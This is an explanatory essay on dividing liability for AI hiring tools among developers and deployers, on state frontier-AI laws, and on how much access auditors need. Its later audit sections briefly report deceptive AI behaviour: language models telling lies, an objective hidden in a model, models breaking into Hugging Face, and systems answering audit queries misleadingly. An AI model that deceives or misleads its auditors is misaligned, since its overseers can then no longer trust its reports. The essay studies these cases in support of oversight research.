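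The new act divides liability by relative fault in lawsuits under existing discrimination law, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. If a court awards an applicant $100,000 and finds the seller 60% at fault and the employer 40%, the seller's share is $60,000. If the employer had used the tool for something other than its intended purpose, the seller would owe nothing. This rule is hard to apply to the parental-leave example. Under US discrimination law, an employer can be liable for a neutral practice with unequal effects even if it meant no harm, so a court might have to compare the faults of companies that all acted reasonably.

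The act addresses the fourth post's concern by voiding contract terms that protect a company from liability for its own part in such discrimination, so a provider can no longer make a customer pay for the provider's share. But a provider can still use its terms of service to help keep a general chatbot outside the law. The act does not cover such a chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for decisions such as hiring and its acceptable-use policy forbids that use.

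It is uncertain when Colorado will enforce any of this. According to LawFuel, the court's stay also covers the new act and lasts until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI will file after the state finishes its rules. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still on hold in early October. The attorney general has said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations." In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the duties begin.

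### Laws for the largest model developers

Other state legislation has focused on developers at the top of the chain. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would initially have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, which included mass casualties and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage, but not discrimination by a hiring tool.

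The bill did assign responsibility when one company modified another's model. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of the result. Below either threshold, the original developer's duties extended to the modified version. If a startup had spent $1 million removing an open model's safeguards, the original developer would still have had to show that it had taken reasonable care against the resulting danger.

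Critics said that no developer can control what strangers do with a model they have downloaded. Supporters answered that the bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety. Noahpinion's *How I Would Regulate AI* predicted that companies would respond to such bills by claiming complete safety, and that nobody would be able to verify the claims.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. Cen, Mądry and their colleagues had made a similar complaint about deployment in 2023. Newsom also asked a group of experts to help develop an alternative. Their work led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which lists Cen in its writing and editing group. The report recommends requiring companies to publish information about their systems under clear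 standards. Because it is a collective document, it is weak evidence of how Cen herself would divide liability.

California then enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires large frontier developers, the companies that train the most computationally demanding models, to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027 on large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and will give them 72 hours to report incidents.

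Such laws are easier to administer than rules for every company in a chain. According to a Carnegie Endowment proposal (2025), only five to ten US firms build frontier systems, which cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each. A regulator can find those firms, and they can afford to comply. But the proposal addresses dangers such as large-scale cyberattacks and biological weapons. A seller of hiring tools could read every safety framework that California requires without learning how a base model treats gaps in a résumé.

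### Open models and unforeseen uses

The dispute over SB 1047 points to a general difficulty with placing duties on model providers. The developer of an open model, which anyone can download and modify, cannot recall downloaded copies or see who uses them. If it had to answer for every modified version, it might stop releasing its models. Startups would then depend more on the few companies that sell access to closed models, giving those companies more of the bargaining power that worried Cen and colleagues.

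Huttenlocher and colleagues proposed a compromise in which developers of open models would follow the same practices as commercial providers in stating intended uses and building guardrails, and a company that used an open model in its service would take responsibility for the model's behavior there. Colorado's act also protects the original developer when an unaffiliated company changes a system's intended use. The developer of an open model can therefore have some duties without being responsible for everything its users do. But a victim may be left with a claim only against a small downstream firm that cannot pay.

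Investors object to duties on the providers of closed models too. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, criticizes proposals for mandatory impact assessments, audits and disclosures, and asks for rules that leave room for small companies. But many small companies are customers of the large ones, and Huttenlocher and colleagues point out that firms that build on general models have too little information about them and little recourse when something goes wrong. A disclosure duty that applied only to the largest providers would help those firms.

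Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed* makes a historical case for protecting upstream companies. The United States eliminated or severely limited the liability of companies that provided railroads, telecommunications, electricity and the internet, and AI models may become just as fundamental to the economy. The comparison is weakest in cases like hiring, because a base model can affect how an employer ranks applicants and an electric utility can't.

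Base-model developers also point out that they cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose product, but the standard in MIT's brief covers only uses that a provider could reasonably have foreseen. Hiring is clearly one of them, since Mądry used it as his main example before Congress in March 2023. Colorado's more generous exemption for companies without actual knowledge gives a base-model developer a reason not to ask what its customers are building. As a remedy, Huttenlocher and colleagues suggested requiring providers of general-purpose AI to monitor how people use their systems, much as drug companies often have to track the effects of medicines already on the market.

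## What auditors need to see

Colorado's act and the frontier laws in California and New York rely largely on what companies report about their own systems. Outsiders need access to the systems to check those reports, but companies resist giving it because they fear losing trade secrets. In *Auditing AI* (September 2023), Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues asked how little access would be enough for an AI audit, meaning a systematic check of an AI system against criteria set in advance. They argued that each demand for disclosure should have a purpose, and that the purpose should determine how much a company must reveal.

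### Four kinds of access

The post divides what a company could disclose into the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model and the trained model. Someone with all four could rebuild the system.

The training data for a hiring tool might be ten years of résumés and hiring decisions. An auditor could learn from these where the records came from, whether the company had cleaned them and whether they included enough women, but not whether the tool discriminates. Developers can produce both fair and discriminatory models from the same records. Cen and colleagues distrusted strict numerical requirements for datasets, since developers can usually find a way around them. They preferred to require developers to disclose and justify how they collect and clean their data.

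The training procedure includes the type of model and the objective function, the quantity that training tries to maximize or minimize. Auditors with access to it can spot bad design choices. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) gave the example of Facebook, which around 2017 weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes when ranking posts. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019. An earlier audit of the formula might have made the company justify the weighting. Still, one procedure can produce very different models, and of the parts an auditor might see, it reveals the most intellectual property.

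The untrained model is the system's structure without the numbers it learns in training. Twitter published something similar for its recommendation algorithm, and outsiders learned from it that half of a user's feed came from accounts the user did not follow. For a hiring tool, the structure might show that the software sorts applicants into job categories before scoring them, but not what scores it gives. According to the post, demanding this kind of access could be a distraction. A large company loses little by publishing its model's structure, because few rivals can afford to train the model, while a small company's model is easier to copy.

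Only the trained model will make the decisions, so only tests of it show unambiguously how the tool behaves. Black-box access, which lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs, is enough to compare acceptance rates across races or to test unusual applicants. Cen and colleagues compared it to crash-testing a car; with full access, an auditor could also inspect every part. They thought black-box access was "more than enough" in many cases, and suggested capping the number of queries because a model can in theory be reconstructed from its outputs.

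They did not think it was always enough. A rejected applicant may want to argue that the developer cleaned its data badly or chose too simple an objective, and the tool's outputs reveal neither. So auditors should also get limited, carefully chosen information about the other three parts, perhaps with heavier requirements for larger companies.

This scheme assumes that a developer has all four things to disclose, but the seller of a hiring tool built on another firm's base model often does not. Usually, the only kind of access such a seller can grant by itself is black-box access to the finished tool. This is a good argument for making black-box access the minimum, though the post does not offer it.

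### Specifications and labels

An auditor also has to know what a system's output is supposed to mean. In *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores*, Cen, Siderius and colleagues listed five possible meanings of a 20% chance of rain in Boston, including rain for a fifth of the day and rain over a fifth of the city. A hiring tool's estimate that an applicant has a 20% chance of success is even less clear. It might reflect the applicant's abilities, or only the fact that the company has hired one other chemistry major, who did poorly.

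One remedy is to adjust the tool to its user, for example by raising women's scores for an employer known to underrate women. The authors thought this could improve decisions but also mislead the people making them, and the adjustment would be wrong as soon as the employer changed its habits. They proposed that AI products come with specifications that explain the inputs and outputs, describe the training data and main modules, and alert users to every update. These would also help divide liability between designers and users. Colorado's 2026 act requires some of the same information.

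In his Senate testimony of June 2023, Mądry spoke about fake content and automated persuasion, such as a Facebook "friend" who is really a bot and slips political messages into conversations about sports. He did not mention audits. He asked lawmakers to require labels on AI-generated content aimed at consumers, speed the adoption of watermarks and other tools for checking authenticity, and promote public understanding of AI. He also suggested that upstream providers of sufficiently capable AI services take on duties borrowed from anti-money-laundering law. They would identify their clients, watch for suspicious activity and report it to agencies such as the FBI. In a footnote he disclosed that he had recently begun a leave from MIT at one of those providers, OpenAI, and was testifying in a personal capacity.

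### An audit of social media feeds

By then he and Cen had designed a complete black-box audit for a different kind of system. In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) proposed a way to check how platforms choose the posts each user sees. They expected US courts to strike down any fixed standard of acceptable content, so they took each user's own choices as the standard. A user's baseline feed is what they would see without filtering, such as posts from followed accounts in chronological order. The platform may rearrange this feed and add advertisements or suggestions, but the new feed should not influence the user's decisions very differently from the baseline.

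The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor prepares a set of user profiles. These can be invented, so the audit needs no private data.
2. For each profile, the platform's filtering algorithm produces a feed of *m* posts, and a baseline algorithm produces another.
3. A random shuffle hides from the auditor which feed is which.
4. The auditor fits a statistical model to each feed, which gives two sets of estimated parameters, θ′ and θ″.
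5. The auditor measures the distance between the estimates. If it is too large for any profile, the platform fails.

"Too large" means that

(θ′ − θ″)ᵀ I (θ′ − θ″) > (2/m) × χ²ᵣ(1 − α)

Here *I* is the Fisher information, which measures how much one post reveals about the parameters. The auditor calculates the left side twice, once with each feed's *I*, and the platform can fail on either result. On the right, *r* is the number of parameters, α is the tolerated rate of false alarms, and χ²ᵣ(1 − α) is a cutoff from the chi-squared distribution.

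Suppose the auditor tests one profile with 50-post feeds, sets α at 5% and models only the share of posts about politics. The threshold is then about 0.15. If politics makes up 20% of the baseline feed and 40% of the filtered one, the two distances are 0.25 and 0.17, and the platform fails. If the filtered share is 30%, the distances are about 0.06 and 0.05, and the platform passes.

The authors proved that, for long feeds, a test of this form wrongly fails a platform on a given profile with probability at most α. This guarantee mainly protects platforms that comply. They also proved that the test is the best in its class at catching violations, but only for models with a single parameter. The actual audit approximates this test because one quantity in the proof is unknown in practice.

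The proof assumes that the posts in a feed are independent draws from one distribution, and that this distribution belongs to a family the auditor has chosen. Real feeds probably violate the first assumption, since a platform has reason to avoid showing the same story twice. The second assumption leaves a lot to the auditor's judgment. An auditor who models only the share of political posts, for example, would not notice if the platform replaced one candidate's posts with another's.

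The audit builds on earlier work by Cen and Shah. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) criticized that work for protecting a hypothetical "most gullible" user. If that user is unrealistically gullible, the auditor will announce too many violations. The guarantee limits how often the auditor sees a difference between feeds where none exists, but it does not answer this objection, because a real difference may still be too small to influence an actual person. Cen and colleagues acknowledged a limitation in the other direction, that a user who enjoys conspiracy theories would keep getting them.

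### Audits as hypothesis tests

Cen and Alur extended this statistical approach to AI audits in general. They argued that auditors should have at least black-box access, because the evidence it provides is certain to be about the system being audited. Such access also lets auditors test a system before its release and reuse the same test after the developer changes the model's design. But they said it cannot reveal a developer's intentions, which often matter in US law.

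In their framework, the auditor expresses a requirement as a function *g*, and a system *f* complies if g(f) ≤ 0. A rule that two groups' acceptance rates may differ by at most η becomes

g(f) = |rate for group 1 − rate for group 2| − η

The auditor then starts from a null hypothesis, a default belief kept until the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Cen and Alur compared this to a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes compliance, the auditor bears the burden of proof, and the company has a reason to hand over as little data as possible. If the auditor presumes noncompliance, the company has to supply enough evidence to clear itself.

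New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. The city's rules call for enough historical data to make the audit "statistically significant," but they do not specify a null hypothesis, which leaves open whether the auditor should presume that a tool is fair or biased. A statistically significant result can reject a null hypothesis but cannot confirm it. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair and it is fair, more data will not produce the significant result that the rules seem to require.

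The criterion matters as much as the presumption. In a hypothetical example that is not from the paper, an auditor sends a hiring tool 500 independently drawn profiles from each of two groups, and the tool accepts 250 (50%) from the first and 210 (42%) from the second. If the criterion is equal acceptance rates, the tool fails. The gap is about 2.5 standard errors, and one at least that large would occur only about 1% of the time if the true rates were equal. But US regulators also use a four-fifths guideline, under which an acceptance rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. The ratio here is 84%, so the tool passes under that guideline. A seller that could choose the criterion after seeing the results would choose the guideline, so the auditor must set the criterion before the test.

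Even then, the outcome can depend on the auditor's presumption. The sample does not refute a presumption that the true ratio is at least 80%. But if the auditor presumes that the ratio is below 80%, the seller has to prove otherwise, and the sample's 84% is only 0.7 standard errors above that threshold. At the same acceptance rates, the seller would need about 2,700 profiles per group to prove compliance at the usual 5% level.

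Once the criterion, the tolerated error rate and the assumptions about applicants are fixed, the auditor can work out whether black-box access will provide enough evidence. For Local Law 144, Cen and Alur saw no clear need for more than black-box access, since the law concerns a tool's results, not its reasoning. They noted that repeated audits need corrections for multiple testing. An auditor who checked 20 criteria at the 5% level would expect one false alarm even if the system met them all.

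### The case for deeper access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that testing only inputs and outputs misses too much. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they may not detect rare failures or deliberately hidden behavior. If one input in a million triggers a failure, 10,000 random queries have only about a 1% chance of finding it. A developer that knows the test can also change the system's answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

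With white-box access, an auditor can use a model's internal calculations to search for inputs that break it, look for the mechanisms behind a harmful answer, or fine-tune the model to see whether it has dangerous abilities that it does not normally show. Casper and colleagues also wanted outside-the-box access, their term for access to documentation, training data, source code and internal test results. They noted that black-box access keeps an auditor from studying a system's components separately. In a supply chain, where information about each component already gets lost between layers, an auditor with only black-box access might therefore prove that a hiring tool is biased without learning whose component to repair.

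Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest. Cen and Alur did not claim that black-box access was sufficient for every audit, and they cited Casper and colleagues on how little it reveals about fixing a problem. Casper and colleagues tied the level of access to the level of scrutiny an audit is meant to provide. Much of the difference comes from the kind of audit each group had in mind. Cen and Alur started with a stated requirement that the auditor can measure, such as a limit on the gap between acceptance rates. Casper and colleagues were also concerned with dangers that nobody has yet identified, for which an auditor cannot draw a representative sample of test cases.

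They differ more sharply on the risks of access. The 2023 post treated the fear of leaks as a reason not to require every developer to give full access, even in private. Casper and colleagues thought companies could manage this risk. For example, auditors could run any procedure on a model through an interface that prevents them from copying its weights, or they could work in secure facilities. If such safeguards work, the strongest argument for limiting auditors to black-box access applies only to audits that do not need more.

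### What outside tests miss

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) later studied this question experimentally in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the target model each network could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

Deeper access hardly helped in measuring the gap between two groups' average predictions. Across 1,650 small models, it reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.01 to 0.03. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditing network was fairly large. This supports the 2023 view of black-box access, at least for hiring audits.

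The second experiment undermines part of that view. A dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Auditors that saw only the model's yes-or-no decisions detected this no better than chance, however many queries they made. Cen and Alur had written that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to a system's behavior in practice, although they listed manipulation as an open problem later in the paper. Access to all the model's layers raised the average detection score to roughly 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor without white-box access might get around some manipulation by also testing the product as an anonymous customer and comparing the answers.

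In the third experiment, the auditors had to detect lies told by four large language models. They scored 0.90 on the same scale with 3,000 transcripts but no view of the models' internals, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer. However, auditors with full access and the most data averaged 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not seen in training, so deeper access did not make them reliable lie detectors in general.

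The first two experiments used artificial models with only five input features, and the authors note that other methods might do better with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and others that is consistent with Casper and colleagues' argument. A team with access to a language model's weights and training data uncovered an objective that the organizers had hidden in the model, while a team with only black-box access did not.

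### Access in federal policy and Illinois law

The US Commerce Department had already concluded that the right level of access depends on what an auditor is trying to find out. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), part of the department's report on AI accountability, states that black-box access may be enough to find unlawful discrimination. Commenters told the agency that assessing how criminals could misuse an advanced model may require much more access. One wanted auditors to have the same access as someone who had stolen the model, and pointed to the New York Federal Reserve, which places teams inside major banks. NTIA also warned that access can expose trade secrets and personal data, and that researchers may face lawsuits for testing systems without permission. It recommended vetting researchers and controlling what they can see, but did not create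 a right of access.

Without such a right, outsiders have to accept the company's terms. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything not already public.

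Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires yearly audits from January 1, 2028. The requirement applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't require independent audits, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out.

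According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. But the developer still hires the auditor, so Cen and Alur would call this an external audit and reserve "third-party" for auditors the company does not hire, such as regulators and journalists.

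The audit also covers less than the word suggests. Cooley describes it as a check on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, along with a review of the developer's internal controls. It will have to rely heavily on what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box information. The safety framework that the developer must follow covers catastrophic risks, which do not include biased hiring. Morrison Foerster summarizes catastrophic risks as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

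New York City's law takes nearly the opposite approach. Its auditors measure a hiring tool's results and don't have to examine how it was built. An auditor in New York could find that a tool rejects too many women, and an auditor in Illinois could confirm that the developer of the tool's base model follows its own safety framework. Neither would have to find out which company's component caused the rejections.
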